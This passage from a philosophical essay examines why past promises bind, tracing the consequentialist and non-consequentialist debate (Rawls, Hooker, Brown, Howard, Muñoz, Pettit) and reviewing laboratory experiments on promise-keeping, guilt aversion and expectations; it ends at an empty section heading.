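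Scanlon's account is harder to apply to the profligate pal, who promises to repay a loan when nobody believes he will. The lender doesn't expect repayment, so Principle F doesn't apply. Scanlon says the pal should repay the money out of gratitude for what was really a gift. That may be so, but it makes the promise irrelevant to why he should repay.

### The judge and the legislator

Rawls (1955), in *Two Concepts of Rules*, defended utilitarianism by separating the justification of a practice from the justification of an act that falls under it. In his first example, punishment, a boy asks his father why J was put in jail yesterday, and the father answers that J robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. If the boy asks instead why people put other people in jail at all, the father might say that it protects good people from bad ones. The judge sentences J because of his past crime, while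 the legislator decides whether to have prisons by considering their future effects.

Critics had objected that a utilitarian would hang an innocent man if everyone thought he was guilty and his death would deter a wave of crime. Rawls replied that we have to ask who would have the power to do this, and under what rules. He imagined an institution called "telishment", in which senior officials may frame an innocent man whenever a certain kind of crime becomes common and the officials think framing him would be best for society. People would never know whether a convict was guilty, and they would worry about being next. Rawls compared punishing the innocent to running a shop in which prices change at random and customers learn the price only after agreeing to buy. He thought it very unlikely that utilitarian arguments could justify such an institution.

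Rawls applied the same distinction to promises. He accepted Ross's point that the effect on the general practice can't explain why a private promise to a dying man binds. He thought the mistake was to assume that a utilitarian who has made a promise may decide whether to keep it by weighing results. People make promises to give up that freedom, so that others can plan. Someone might argue on utilitarian grounds for changing the rules of chess, but a player can't use those grounds to justify an illegal move. If a child broke a promise and explained only that breaking it was best on the whole, we would correct her, because she hadn't yet understood what a promise is. She could still plead that keeping it would have had extremely severe consequences, since the practice allows that excuse.

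A critic could understand all this and still ask why he should keep to the rules when he can see that breaking them would do more good. In chess he can stop playing. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls answered that if you use a just practice for your own benefit, it is unfair not to do your part. That is a good reason, but it rests on fairness, whereas his 1955 account relied on good effects. It also doesn't answer Scanlon's objection, because breaking your promise to Ana would be unfair to everyone who keeps promises and not especially to her.

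### The best rules to teach

Brad Hooker's rule consequentialism holds that an act is wrong if it breaks the set of rules that would be expected to do the most good, with some priority for the worst off, if nearly everyone in each new generation internalised it. The theory doesn't depend on the practices people happen to have. Hooker wanted his theory to give promises the features that Ross and others attributed to them, including that the duty to keep a promise depends on past events and not on whether keeping it does anyone any good.

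Hooker argues that a simple rule of keeping promises does more good than a rule of keeping them only when that is useful. Promisors often find it inconvenient to keep their word. If the rule had that exception, they would too easily persuade themselves that it applied, and promisees would feel insecure. The simpler rule is better even though people who follow it will sometimes do things that benefit nobody. On this view, Alyssa should write her review.

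A common objection is that rule consequentialism collapses into act consequentialism, because whenever breaking a rule would do more good, a better rule would contain an exception for that case. Hooker can answer that each exception makes the rules harder to teach and remember, and that eventually this added difficulty would outweigh the good done by another exception.

Liberman worries that Hooker's argument would also rule out exceptions we accept. We think people may break a promise when it conflicts with something more important, or when they made it because of false information. But a promisor who wants to get out of a promise can persuade himself that one of these exceptions applies as easily as he can persuade himself that the promise is useless. If the risk of self-deception rules out the exception for useless promises, it should rule out these too. One possible reply, Liberman suggests,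 is that other people may be better judges than the promisor, so the best rules might allow a fairly wide range of exceptions and tell other people to blame anyone who abuses them. But with that safeguard, Hooker has less reason to leave out the exception for useless promises, and it becomes uncertain again whether Alyssa has to write her review.

### Being open to blame

In *The Normative Force of Promising*, Woods thinks the best set of rules would contain an exception for some deathbed promises. Say you promise a dying friend that you will water her ugly plant twice a week, which is a nuisance. Nobody else knows about the promise, breaking it would harm no one, and people already cope with plenty of exceptions to other rules. But Woods thinks you still have a reason to water the plant. Similarly, a profligate friend who breaks his promise to someone who lent him money may owe the lender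 some gratitude, but he also wrongs the lender by breaking the promise.

Woods bases the reason to keep a promise on the fact that anyone who breaks a valid promise becomes liable to blame. Being liable to blame is different from deserving or receiving it. In an example based on P. G. Wodehouse's Drones Club, members have to try to steal a policeman's helmet whenever they get the chance, and the others may throw bread rolls at anyone who doesn't. Boffy, a new member, misses his chance. The others let him off because he is inexperienced, but he couldn't have complained if they had pelted him. Similarly, your dead friend will never blame you for letting her plant die, but you are still liable to her blame.

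Most of us don't want to be in that position, even if we are sure that nobody will ever blame us, so if we have reasons to do what satisfies our desires, we have a reason to keep our promises. The account also explains why the reason concerns Ana in particular, because under the rules of promising she is usually the person entitled to blame you or let you off.

The obvious difficulty is that some people may not care whether they are liable to blame. Woods accepts that such people, who he says are rare, would have only the other, ordinary reasons to keep their word. He also accepts that you have more reason to keep a promise to your saintly mother than to an acquaintance who broke his promise to you last week. A less comfortable implication is that you have more reason to keep promises to people whose blame you dread than to people you can safely look down on.

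Woods's reason is forward-looking in one sense, because you keep the promise so that you don't end up in a condition you dislike. But you can't tell whether somebody is in that condition from how things are afterwards. You are liable to blame for the same dead plant if you promised to water it, but not if you didn't.

### What a rule is for and what it refers to

Future effects can therefore justify a rule whose content refers to the past. Rawls's judge has to find out who robbed the bank, and he can't learn that from the legislator's reasons for having prisons. The same is true of gratitude and reparation. A society might do best if it taught children to return kindnesses and make up for the damage they do, but a child who has learned these rules still has to remember who was kind to her and whose window she broke.

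To follow a rule of this kind, you may need information that an act consequentialist doesn't. Suppose you promised the envelope to Ana, but Ben misheard you and thinks you promised it to him. Both have put down the same deposit, both would be equally upset, and nobody else will ever hear about it. An act consequentialist needs to know only what each expects and would lose, and will find no reason to favour either. Under Hooker's rule, you have to give the envelope to Ana. If you have forgotten which of them you promised it to, you can fully understand why people should keep their promises and still not know who should get it.

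## Counting the past as part of the outcome

If Ben has misheard you and thinks that you promised him the envelope, an act consequentialist who looks only at expectations and losses has no reason to favour Ana. But consequentialists can also hold that a broken promise is bad in itself, even if nobody ever finds out about it. Giving the envelope to Ben then has the worse outcome, so an act consequentialist can tell you to keep your promise.

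### Dreier's recipe

*Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011) quotes James Dreier's 1993 description of this method. To consequentialize a theory, you take the features of an act that the theory treats as morally relevant and build them into the consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, you count it as a bad consequence "that a promise has been broken". You then decide how bad it is. If you agree with Ross that a weightier duty can override a promise, you give a broken promise a finite penalty. If you think nobody should ever break a promise, you rank every outcome without a broken promise above every outcome with one, however much good breaking it would do.

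With a penalty of 10 units, breaking the promise in Ross's original case produces 1,001 − 10 = 991 units of good, and keeping it produces 1,000. You should then break it only if doing so would produce more than 1,010 units before the penalty. Ross had a larger difference in mind, which a consequentialist can match by raising the penalty.

The method needs the widest sense of "outcome", so Brown treats an outcome as a whole possible world, including its past. The economist Amartya Sen uses "culmination outcome" for a final result alone and "comprehensive outcome" for a result together with the way it came about. *On "Consequentialism" and the Capability Approach* (Qizilbash 2021) uses an example from Sen to show why the difference might matter to someone. Two people are equally ill-nourished, one because she is on hunger strike and the other because she can't get food. A description of how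 much each has eaten leaves out the choice that one of them made.

The table applies this to the envelope case. The envelope is worth 10 units of welfare to either person, and a broken promise lowers the value of the outcome by 10.

| What happened last spring | What you do now | Culmination outcome | What the comprehensive outcome adds | Welfare | Welfare minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
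| You promised Ana | Give to Ana | Ana has the envelope | You kept a promise | 10 | 10 |
| You promised Ana | Give to Ben | Ben has the envelope | You broke a promise | 10 | 0 |
| You promised Ben | Give to Ana | Ana has the envelope | You broke a promise | 10 | 0 |
| You promised Ben | Give to Ben | Ben has the envelope | You kept a promise | 10 | 10 |

You never choose among all four rows, because you have already promised one of them and not the other. Muñoz (2020), in *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, points out that the past is the same whatever you do, so past facts alone can't make one option worse than another. If making a promise were worth 5 units, for example, you would add 5 to both options, and your choice would stay the same. The options differ in whether they keep the promise or break it, so the penalty attaches to the relation between last spring's promise and what you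 do today.

Pettit (2024), in *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, counts anything you bring about by acting as you do as a consequence of your act. Given that you promised Ana, you bring about a broken promise by giving the envelope to Ben, so on this view the breach is a consequence, even though your act doesn't cause it in the way that it causes Ben to be richer.

### Rewards for keeping, penalties for breaking

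A consequentialist could instead add 10 units for every kept promise. Once you have made a promise, this gives the same verdicts as the penalty, because keeping it still scores 10 more than breaking it. The two methods differ when you are deciding whether to make a promise.

Suppose you promise a friend that you will blink within the next minute, and then you blink. If a kept promise is worth 10 units, you have done 10 units of good. A hundred such promises would do as much good as the 1,000-unit service in Ross's example. It would follow, absurdly, that you should keep promising to blink unless you could do something more useful. Making the reward proportional to the value of what you promise would not help much. If a promised benefit counted double, you should promise every benefit you were already going to provide. This duty to make promises would exist even if your promises reassured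 nobody, unlike the one Cholbi described.

The penalty avoids the problem because keeping a promise adds nothing to the score, so promising to blink is pointless. It also gives you a mild reason not to make promises lightly. If you break one promise in twenty, each promise you make lowers the score by 0.5 units on average, so a promise is worth making only if it does at least that much good.

But a penalty that is the same whoever breaks the promise creates a different difficulty. Suppose Ben drives a taxi and can't buy fuel tonight unless you give him the envelope. Carla and Dev have each promised to visit somebody, and both will stay at home if there is no taxi. Counting only the broken promises, the total penalty is 20 units if you keep your promise to Ana, because Carla and Dev will break theirs, and 10 if you break yours, because they will keep theirs. The penalty therefore implies that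 you should break your promise to Ana.

Hurley (2018), in *New Consequentialism and the New Doing-Allowing Distinction*, treats the opposite verdict as common sense. In his view, you ought not to break a promise even if two other people would then keep promises they would otherwise break. Nozick made the same point about rights. A theory that tells us to minimise violations will sometimes require us to commit one, but most people think a right rules out violating it even to prevent more violations. It isn't certain that Ross would have agreed about promises, because according to Orsi (2012), in *David Ross, Ideal Utilitarianism, and the Intrinsic Value of Acts*, he never considered a case in which breaking one promise leads other people to keep two.

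### A different ranking for each person

The usual solution is to let the value of an outcome differ from person to person, which philosophers call agent-relative value. In your ranking, breaking a promise yourself lowers an outcome's value by 10 units, while promises that Carla and Dev break don't lower it at all. In Carla's ranking, only the promises she breaks count. You should then keep your promise to Ana, even if Carla and Dev break theirs.

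Making the ranking relative to the agent may not be enough. Muñoz discusses a case in which the only way to prevent murders you have set in motion is to commit another. Similarly, breaking your promise to Ana today might be the only way to stop yourself breaking two others tomorrow. Your own ranking would then favour breaking it. Anyone who still thinks you should keep your word to Ana must also make the ranking relative to the moment of choice, so that only a promise you break now counts against you.

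| What costs 10 units | What will happen unless you break your promise to Ana | Keep it | Break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any broken promise | Carla and Dev will each break one | −20 | −10 |
| Any promise that you break | Carla and Dev will each break one | 0 | −10 |
| Any promise that you break | You will break two tomorrow | −20 | −10 |
| Any promise that you break now | You will break two tomorrow | 0 | −10 |

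The ranking can also allow exceptions. In *Précis*, a summary of his book *Commonsense Consequentialism*, Portmore thinks this is an advantage over other theories. Many people believe that you should not commit a murder to prevent two others but might have to if the number were large enough. To get this result for promises, you could count breaking your own promise as 50 units of badness and anybody else's breach as 10. You should then break your promise only if this would prevent more than five other breaches.

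Gratitude and reparation need agent-relative value for the same reason as promises, whereas desert-adjusted value can usually do without it.

### Brown's theorem

Several philosophers have suggested that the recipe works for every moral theory. If so, consequentialism would rule nothing out. Brown shows that the recipe has limits. He doesn't think "consequentialism" has one correct definition, so he chooses one that makes consequentializing as easy as possible while keeping the idea that right acts maximise the good.

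In Brown's model, a choice consists of an agent and a finite set of possible worlds available to the agent. A moral theory picks out the permissible worlds in each set. The theory is consequentialist if there is exactly one ranking of all possible worlds such that, in every choice, the permissible worlds are those at least as good as every alternative. The ranking must be complete, so that for any two worlds one is at least as good as the other, and transitive, so that if *z* is at least as good as *y* and *y* is at least as good as *x*, then *z* is at least as good as *x*.

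Brown proves that a theory is consequentialist in this sense exactly when it satisfies three conditions. In the table, *R*ᵢ(*A*) stands for the worlds that agent *i* may choose from the set *A*.

| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Agent neutrality | *R*ᵢ(*A*) = *R*ⱼ(*A*) | Any two people facing the same options may choose the same ones |
| No moral dilemmas | *R*ᵢ(*A*) is never empty | There is always at least one permissible option |
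| Dominance | If *x* and *y* are in both *A* and *B*, and *R*ᵢ(*A*) contains *x* but not *y*, then *R*ᵢ(*B*) does not contain *y* | If *y* is wrong and *x* is right in one choice, *y* is wrong in every choice that includes *x* |

A single ranking satisfies all three because everyone uses it, a finite set always has a best member, and a world worse than *x* can't be best when *x* is available.

To prove the converse, Brown builds a ranking from the theory's verdicts. He counts *y* as at least as good as *x* if *y* is permissible in a choice between just the two. The ranking is complete because at least one of the two is always permissible. To show that it is transitive, suppose that *y* is at least as good as *x* and *z* is at least as good as *y*, but *z* is not at least as good as *x*. Then only *x* is permissible in a choice between *x* and *z*. By Dominance, *z* is also wrong when all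 three are available. If *y* were permissible among the three, Dominance would make *z* wrong in a choice between *y* and *z*. But *z* is permissible in that choice, so *y* is wrong among the three. By the same reasoning, *x* is wrong too, since otherwise *y* would be wrong in a choice between *x* and *y*. So none of the three is permissible, which violates the rule against dilemmas. Dominance then extends the ranking from pairs to larger sets, and agent neutrality makes it the same for everyone.

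A theory can resist consequentializing by violating any one of the conditions. Say you have promised the same envelope to both Ana and Ben, and you believe that it is always wrong to break a promise. On that view, you have no permissible option. Ross avoids this result because he thinks one promise can override the other. Brown argues that an option is permissible as long as nothing available is better than it, so both options can't be wrong merely because keeping the promise to Ana and keeping the promise to Ben are too different to compare. If he promises to show you one of the most impressive sights in Britain and takes you to Salisbury Cathedral, you can't complain merely because Stonehenge is hard to compare with it.

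Theories that let people settle for a good enough result violate Dominance. Brown's example is a theory that permits any option providing at least 80% of the welfare of every alternative. If the options provide 100, 80 and 120 units, the minimum is 96, so 100 is permissible and 80 is not. If the option providing 120 is replaced by one providing 60, the minimum falls to 80, and 80 becomes permissible although 100 is still available. Gratitude could work like this, if any reasonably generous return is acceptable and what counts as generous depends on what you could have done.

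Agent neutrality matters most for backward-looking reasons. Consider two worlds that are otherwise equally good. In one, you break a promise and Carla keeps hers, and in the other, Carla breaks hers and you keep yours. If each of you could choose between these worlds, common-sense morality would have you choose the second and Carla the first. No single ranking of worlds can support both choices.

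### Whether centred worlds help

Agent-relative value was meant to solve this problem, so Brown considers a ranking of centred worlds. A centred world is a possible world together with a particular person in it. The world where Carla breaks her promise and you keep yours therefore appears twice in the ranking, once centred on you and once centred on Carla, and only the one centred on Carla carries a penalty. One could say that everybody is maximising the same thing, just as two runners in a race both want to win although only one can.

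Brown objects that this produces too many rankings. Suppose your score is −10 for each promise you break, and Carla's is −10 for each promise she breaks. Now add 1,000 to all of Carla's scores. Carla compares worlds by her own scores, and the differences between those haven't changed. Your scores haven't changed either. The old ranking put you and Carla level when neither had broken a promise, and the new one puts Carla far ahead. But both rankings give everyone the same duties, so nothing in your duties or hers could show which ranking is correct.

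Brown concludes that such a theory gives each person something different to maximise, so there is no single thing, the good, that everyone ought to maximise. He does not say that the theory is incoherent, and a consequentializer who is content with a separate ranking for each person could accept this conclusion. But that consequentializer can't claim that we should all make the world as good as possible.

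Brown also acknowledges a possible way round the theorem. His model lets any person face any set of worlds. In real life, the worlds you could bring about may never be the same as those Carla could. If the options never overlap, agent neutrality doesn't rule out anything.

### Howard's private outcomes

Nathan Howard's reply to Brown, in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, also depends on keeping people's options apart. Howard starts from an argument by Mark Schroeder, who is not the Schroeder who wrote *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*. Schroeder's argument concerns killings, but it works equally well for promises. You, Carla and Dev can each prevent the other two from breaking their promises only by breaking your own. If nobody should do this, a single ranking has to put "Carla and Dev break theirs" above "you break yours", and "you and Dev break yours" above "Carla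 breaks hers". But fewer breaches are better than more. Writing ">" for "is better than", and listing those who break their promises, we get:

Carla and Dev > you > you and Dev > Carla > Carla and Dev

The last outcome is the same as the first, so it would have to be better than itself.

Howard argues that the contradiction disappears if we think of outcomes as the agent pictures them. Many consequentialists already hold that you should do what has the best expected outcome, given what you know. In Howard's example, aliens are about to destroy the world, and Lois Lane has enough battery for one call. She doesn't know that Clark Kent is Superman. She thinks Superman's arrival would be worth 10 and Clark's would be worth 1, and that whichever man she calls is 99% likely to be the one who comes. The expected value of calling Superman is 9.9 + 0.01 = 9.91, and that of calling Clark is 0.1 + 0.99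 = 1.09. Lois should call Superman even though the same man would come either way, so two ways of picturing one event can differ in value.

Howard thinks that the same is true of "I break my promise" and "that person breaks a promise", even when the person is you. Only you can think of your own breach as *mine*, so the outcome "I break my promise" is available to you and to nobody else. That outcome can therefore be worse than any number of breaches by other people without giving Carla a reason to break her own promise to prevent yours. Carla faces only the outcome in which you break your promise to Ana, which is much less bad. Everyone ought to do what is best by the same ranking, but each person has different outcomes to choose from.

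This meets Brown's objection, but Howard has to accept that the same breach is worse when the person who commits it thinks of it as their own. He compares this to how two paintings of one landscape can differ in beauty. A legislator who wanted to add up the value of everyone's promises could not include this extra badness, because from the outside your breach is one breach among others. Howard answers that this comes from the duties themselves, since any theory that includes them requires you to care more about your own wrongs than about other people's. He also says he has shown only that his ranking is coherent. He arrives at it by working out what the value of outcomes would have to be if the common-sense duties exist.

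A duty that depends on the past raises a further difficulty. If you wrongly remember promising the envelope to Ben, you will picture the outcome in which Ana gets it as the one that breaks your promise. You should then give it to Ben, although you promised it to Ana. Ross changed his mind about a similar question. According to Orsi, he held in 1930 that if you promise to return a book and it gets lost in the post, you haven't done your duty, however carefully you packed it. By 1939 he thought that your duty was only to set yourself to return it. But even on the later view, your actual promise determines what you should set yourself to do.

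### From matching verdicts to explaining them

Even if a consequentialist theory matched all of Ross's verdicts, it would represent his theory without reducing it to consequentialism. Consequentialism, as Brown defines it, does not include the claim that acts are right *because* their outcomes are best. Brown gives the example of asking you to paint his red house blue. If you build an identical blue house next door instead, his own house is still red. Similarly, a consequentialist copy of Ross's theory may leave the original as it was.

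Brown suggests that a consequentializer can get round this by treating "the good" as a technical term for whatever we ought to maximise, if there is such a thing. Eighteenth-century chemists similarly used "phlogiston" as a name for whatever substance burning things release, and it turned out that there was no such substance. On Brown's definition, Ross's theory would already be a theory of the good, provided that its verdicts fit a single ranking. But the good, defined this way, can't explain why we ought to do anything. If "best" just means "what you ought to bring about", you can't explain why you ought to pay Ana by saying that it would be best.

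A consequentialist who wants an explanation therefore has to say that a kept promise is good in some independent sense. Ross at first denied that it is, writing in *The Right and the Good* that paying a debt adds nothing to the value in the universe apart from any value in the payer's motive. Orsi describes how Ross later accepted what he called situational goods, which include a kept promise, reparation for a wrong and a return of services. Ross thought an observer could fittingly be pleased by any of these, but he insisted that we regard a kept promise as good only because we already think there is a duty to keep it.

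Orsi doesn't find this convincing, because we can come to think of one thing before we think of what explains it. To test whether kept promises have value of their own, he imagines two worlds in which everyone has the same motive, to obey God. In one world people think God wants them to keep their promises, and in the other they think God wants them to break them. God compensates everyone who is let down, so people are equally happy in both. The first world still seems better. This is some evidence that kept promises are good, but it doesn't show whether they are good because we ought to keep them. Ross has to treat the duty as basic and his opponent has to treat the goodness as basic, so neither theory is simpler.

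It also would not follow that we should bring about as many kept promises as possible. Orsi points out that you could honour the value of kept promises by keeping your own. Pettit thinks this amounts to promoting a different good, your own promise-keeping. If he is right, honouring promises in Orsi's sense again requires a separate ranking of outcomes for each person.

### What "better relative to you" means

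In those rankings, a consequentializer has to mean that an outcome is better *relative to* you, not better *for* you. We understand how a moderate dinner can be better for you than an enormous one. But if everyone should do what is best for himself or herself, the theory is egoism, and it might be better for you to keep the envelope. Howard reports that critics find "better relative to you" no easier to understand than "orange relative to you". Mark Schroeder presses the point because consequentialism is appealing largely because of the thought that it can't be wrong to do what is best. That thought uses "best" in its ordinary sense, so it can't support a theory about what is best relative to each person.

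Portmore ranks outcomes by how much reason the agent has to want them. In his example, he must choose between saving his own daughter and ensuring that a stranger saves the stranger's own, slightly more gifted daughter. The second outcome is slightly better for the world, but Portmore has more reason to want the first, and we would criticise a father who didn't prefer it. His argument for this version of consequentialism has two premises. If morality requires you to do something, you have most reason to do it. And if you have most reason to do something, you have most reason to want the world that would result. It follows that morality can require an act only if you have most reason to want its outcome.

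On this account, you should give Ana the envelope because you have more reason to want the world in which you keep your promise. This is a real explanation, and it doesn't rely on a mysterious kind of goodness. But Portmore says he has no general theory of what we have reason to want, and in the strict envelope case it is hard to see why you would have more reason to want this world except that you promised. He could agree and say that the promise gives you a reason to pay Ana by giving you a reason to want a world in which you do. Ross would say that the promise gives you a reason to pay her, and that if you also want the world in which you pay her, you want it because you ought to pay.

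Hurley gives some grounds for preferring Ross's order. He argues that a reason to keep a promise differs from a reason to bring it about that you keep it. If you want Sue to go to a meeting, you can pay her or call in a favour. You could treat yourself the same way, for instance by asking a friend to hold the envelope until Ana arrives because you know you are easily tempted. But you would do this only because you already had a reason to keep your promise and doubted that you would act on it. When you simply hand over the envelope, you don't seem to be managing yourself as you would manage Sue.

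Portmore thinks that whenever we act intentionally, we aim to make the world go a certain way, even if the aim is only that we perform the act. Hurley, in *Exiting the Consequentialist Circle*, answers that people confuse two senses of "bringing about". Whatever you do, you make it true that you did it, so when you keep a promise you bring it about that you kept one, but it doesn't follow that this was your reason. Someone who donates money to prevent a famine aims to bring about a state of affairs, whereas someone who keeps a promise may do it out of respect for the person they promised. Hurley concedes that there may be other arguments for thinking that all reasons are reasons to bring something about, but says the distinction shifts the burden of proof to those who think so.

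### Acts that respond to the past

Muñoz grants that action might be entirely a matter of producing outcomes, but argues that consequentializers in particular can't believe this. They want to keep the idea that it is never wrong to produce the best outcome. In his view, we find this idea compelling only if there is nothing to an act besides the outcome it aims at. Few people find the same idea compelling about belief, because beliefs are supposed to fit the facts, however useful they might be. Some acts, such as keeping a promise or punishing a crime, also seem to be responses to something that has already happened. If they are, an act could be wrong because it is the wrong response, even though it has the best outcome.

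To rule this out, a consequentializer would have to find every moral difference in what acts produce. Muñoz describes a villain who can make people vanish by willing it. In one version, five people will vanish unless he makes a sixth vanish, which he does. In the other, all six are about to vanish. He can save either the five or the one, and he saves the five. The later effects are identical. Most non-consequentialists think he kills someone in the first version but only lets someone die in the second, and that this difference matters.

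A consequentializer could point out that the two outcomes differ if they include the past, because the sixth person was in danger beforehand in only one of them. Muñoz replies that this concedes the argument. If a past fact is the only thing that makes the difference, then we have a reason to respond to the past, even if we call that fact part of the outcome.

The strict envelope case has the same structure, because giving Ana the envelope has the same later effects whichever of them you promised it to. If Muñoz is right, anyone who handles the case by counting the broken promise as part of the outcome has accepted the kind of reason Ross defended, and can no longer reject Ross's view on the ground that only outcomes could matter. Muñoz's argument isn't directed at people who, like Seth Lazar, want only a representation, and it doesn't affect them.

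### Fidelity as a good

A consequentialist can try to explain why a kept promise should count as good. Some see no need to. The philosopher A. C. Ewing thought that lying is bad simply because it is lying, and that this needs no more explanation than the badness of pain. Others don't list kept promises among the basic goods. Peter Railton, whom Brown quotes, gives happiness, knowledge, purposeful activity, autonomy, solidarity, respect and beauty as examples. Someone who used only these would have to explain the value of keeping a promise through one of them, perhaps respect or solidarity.

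Pettit has a more developed answer that doesn't need agent-relative value. He argues that some goods depend on what a person would have done if things had been different. A colleague who helps you move house in the hope of gaining a favour gives you only the help, but a friend also gives you something you can rely on, because your friend would have come even if it had been inconvenient. In the same way, you give Ana your fidelity if you keep your promise and would have kept it in a wide range of other circumstances. Pettit thinks she has this good even if she is mistaken about your attitude at the time.

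This helps with the taxi case. Carla and Dev will visit the people they promised to visit if you break your promise to Ana, but they would have stayed at home without the taxi. Ana loses your fidelity, and nobody else gains any. Pettit makes this point about respect, asking how your disrespect could lead other people to act out of genuine respect. In unusual cases, your breach could shock two unreliable people into becoming reliable, and a theory that gives everyone the same aim would then seem to favour breaking your promise. But such cases are much rarer than ones in which you merely cause other people to do what they promised.

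Pettit says fidelity is good because people can rely on it. But Ben, who misheard you, relies on you as much as Ana does and would be let down just as badly. To explain why only Ana would lose your fidelity, Pettit has to say that you can keep a promise only to someone you made it to. Ana's claim to this good therefore still depends on what you said to her last spring.

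## Experiments on why people keep promises and return kindness

Suppose you promised the envelope to Ana, but Ben wrongly thinks you promised it to him, so both expect it equally. Economists have created similar situations in laboratory experiments with real money. If people keep promises only because they dislike disappointing others, they should treat Ana and Ben alike, but if they do so because they promised, they should favour Ana.

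### Messages and guilt

In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) put students in pairs. One student, A, could end the game with $5 each or trust the other, B. If A trusted B, B could either take $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gave A $12 unless it came up 1. So an A who got nothing couldn't be sure that B had been selfish.

When nobody could send messages, 44% of Bs chose to roll. When B could first write A a note, 67% of Bs rolled, and the share of As who trusted B rose from 56% to 74%. Notes from A to B made no significant difference.

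Charness and Dufwenberg explain this by guilt aversion, the idea that people feel bad when they give others less than the others expected. Suppose B feels each dollar of A's disappointment like a loss of 70 cents. If B thinks A is 80% sure that B will roll, he thinks A expects $8, which is 80% of the $10 that a roll pays A on average. Taking the $14 then feels like getting 14 − 5.60 = $8.40, so B would rather roll and get $10. If he thinks A is only 40% sure, taking the $14 feels like getting $11.20, so he takes it. On this theory, a promise works by raising what B thinks A expects.

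The evidence partly fits the theory. When Bs could send notes, those who rolled gave much higher estimates of A's confidence in them than those who didn't. But a B who already intends to roll may assume that A can guess it. Bs who promised also gave only slightly higher estimates than the others (63% against 55%), although 79% of them rolled, compared with 33% of the others.

Some of that difference may come from who chooses to promise. In the experiment reported in *Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?*, people who made promises were more trustworthy even if their messages never arrived. But when the experimenters prevented everyone from promising, people cooperated just as much on average. The researchers concluded that cooperative people are more likely to make promises, not that promises make people cooperative.

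Another possible explanation is that Bs worried about what the experimenters would think of them. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a repeat of the experiment under a double-blind procedure meant to remove that worry. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones.

### Switching partners

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated a promise from the expectation it creates. He had 192 students in Jena play eight rounds, with a new partner each time. Each pair exchanged short messages before either student knew who would make the decision, and most students promised to roll. The computer then made one student in each pair the "dictator", who alone chose between the same two options as B, with payoffs in euros.

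Before the dictators chose, the computer gave half of them a new recipient from another pair. It told the dictators about the switch but didn't tell the recipients. Dictators could read their new recipient's earlier conversation, and did so in 96% of cases. In the envelope case, this is as if you had promised Ana, Carla had promised Ben, and you now had to decide what to do for Ben. Ben doesn't know about the switch, so he expects as much from you as he would from Carla.

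After the dictators had decided, Vanberg asked them to guess, on a scale from 0 to 1, how confident their recipient was that they would roll.

| Did the dictator promise to roll? | Recipient | Recipient's confidence, as guessed by the dictator | Dictators who rolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The person the dictator talked to | 0.80 | 73% |
| Yes | New, with a promise from someone else | 0.76 | 54% |
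| Yes | New, with no promise | 0.62 | 52% |
| No | The person the dictator talked to | 0.60 | 52% |
| No | New, with a promise from someone else | 0.70 | 54% |
| No | New, with no promise | 0.58 | 56% |

The first two rows are the main test. The dictators in both had promised to roll, and chance decided who got a new recipient, so a difference in character can't explain the result. Both groups guessed that their recipients were about equally confident of a roll, but 73% rolled for the person they had promised, and only 54% rolled for someone another dictator had promised.

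The small gap in guessed confidence, 0.80 against 0.76, probably doesn't explain this, because a promise from someone else raised the dictators' guesses by much more, from 0.62 to 0.76, but hardly changed what they did.

Vanberg's result counts against the idea that people keep promises out of a general wish to meet expectations. It is less of a problem for Scanlon, whose principle covers only expectations you deliberately raise. You didn't raise Ben's, so on Scanlon's view you owe him nothing. Testing his view requires changing how much the promisee expects while keeping the promise the same.

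### Changing the expectation and keeping the promise

Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, ran an experiment with 280 students in Los Angeles. A "dictator", who would decide how much money to give a recipient, could first send the recipient a message. The recipient then chose whether to stay in the game. Both then learned the chance that the dictator would be able to give anything, which was 5 in 6 with a reliable device and 1 in 6 with an unreliable one. Each dictator decided how much to give under each device if giving turned out to be possible. She could give up to $4, and the recipient got $3 for every dollar given.

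Dictators who had promised gave the recipient an average of $7.08 with the reliable device and $6.48 with the unreliable one. For dictators who hadn't promised, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant. Ederer and Stremitzer suggest that people care about someone's expectations only, or mainly, when they have supported those expectations with a promise. This resembles Lovett and Riedener's view that you have a special reason to meet an expectation you created. But dictators chose whether to promise, so those who did may already have been more sensitive to expectations.

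The effect is also small. Dictators who had made a promise thought their recipients expected $7.18 on average with the reliable device and $1.28 with the unreliable one. Their gifts fell by 60 cents, compared with a $5.90 fall in what they thought recipients expected.

A defender of Scanlon could answer that the experiment changed the wrong expectation. With the unreliable device, recipients expected little money mainly because the dictator would probably be unable to give any. They could still trust her to keep her word if she was able to. The dictators' guesses about this trust changed much less, from 0.72 to 0.64. Ederer and Stremitzer note that guilt might depend on this trust instead of on the money recipients expected.

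In *Promises, Expectations & Causation* (2018), Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues changed both factors at once. They used Vanberg's game but told each pair after the conversation that the chance of a switch was either 25% or 75%. Recipients who had received a promise were less confident when a switch was likely, and dictators realised this. The table covers dictators who had promised to roll and whose recipient had received a promise from someone.

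| Chance of a switch | Recipient's confidence, as guessed by the dictator | Rolled for their own promisee | Rolled for someone else's promisee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.80 | 51% | 47% |
| 75% | 0.66 | 58% | 28% |

Dictators were no more likely to keep their own promises when they thought the other person expected more. They did respond to expectations when they faced someone who had received a promise from another person, which is the reverse of what Ederer and Stremitzer's theory predicts. The results support Vanberg only when a switch of partners was likely. When it was unlikely, the rates were 51% and 47%, too close to show a preference for keeping one's own promise.

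Three members of this team then switched partners in Charness and Dufwenberg's original game, in which only B sends a message. The results were almost the opposite of Vanberg's. Among Bs who had promised, 74% rolled for their own promisee and 70% for someone else's, but only 59% rolled for someone who had received no promise. Here the partner's expectation seemed to matter, and it made little difference who had created it.

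The experimenters suggest that Vanberg's conversations produced something closer to an agreement, in which each student promised to roll if the other would. People may feel bound by a deal with a particular partner in a way they don't by a note sent to a stranger. If so, the best evidence that people value keeping their word for its own sake comes from mutual promises, but Ross's duty of fidelity also covers one-sided promises, including your promise to Ana.

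### Promises outside the laboratory

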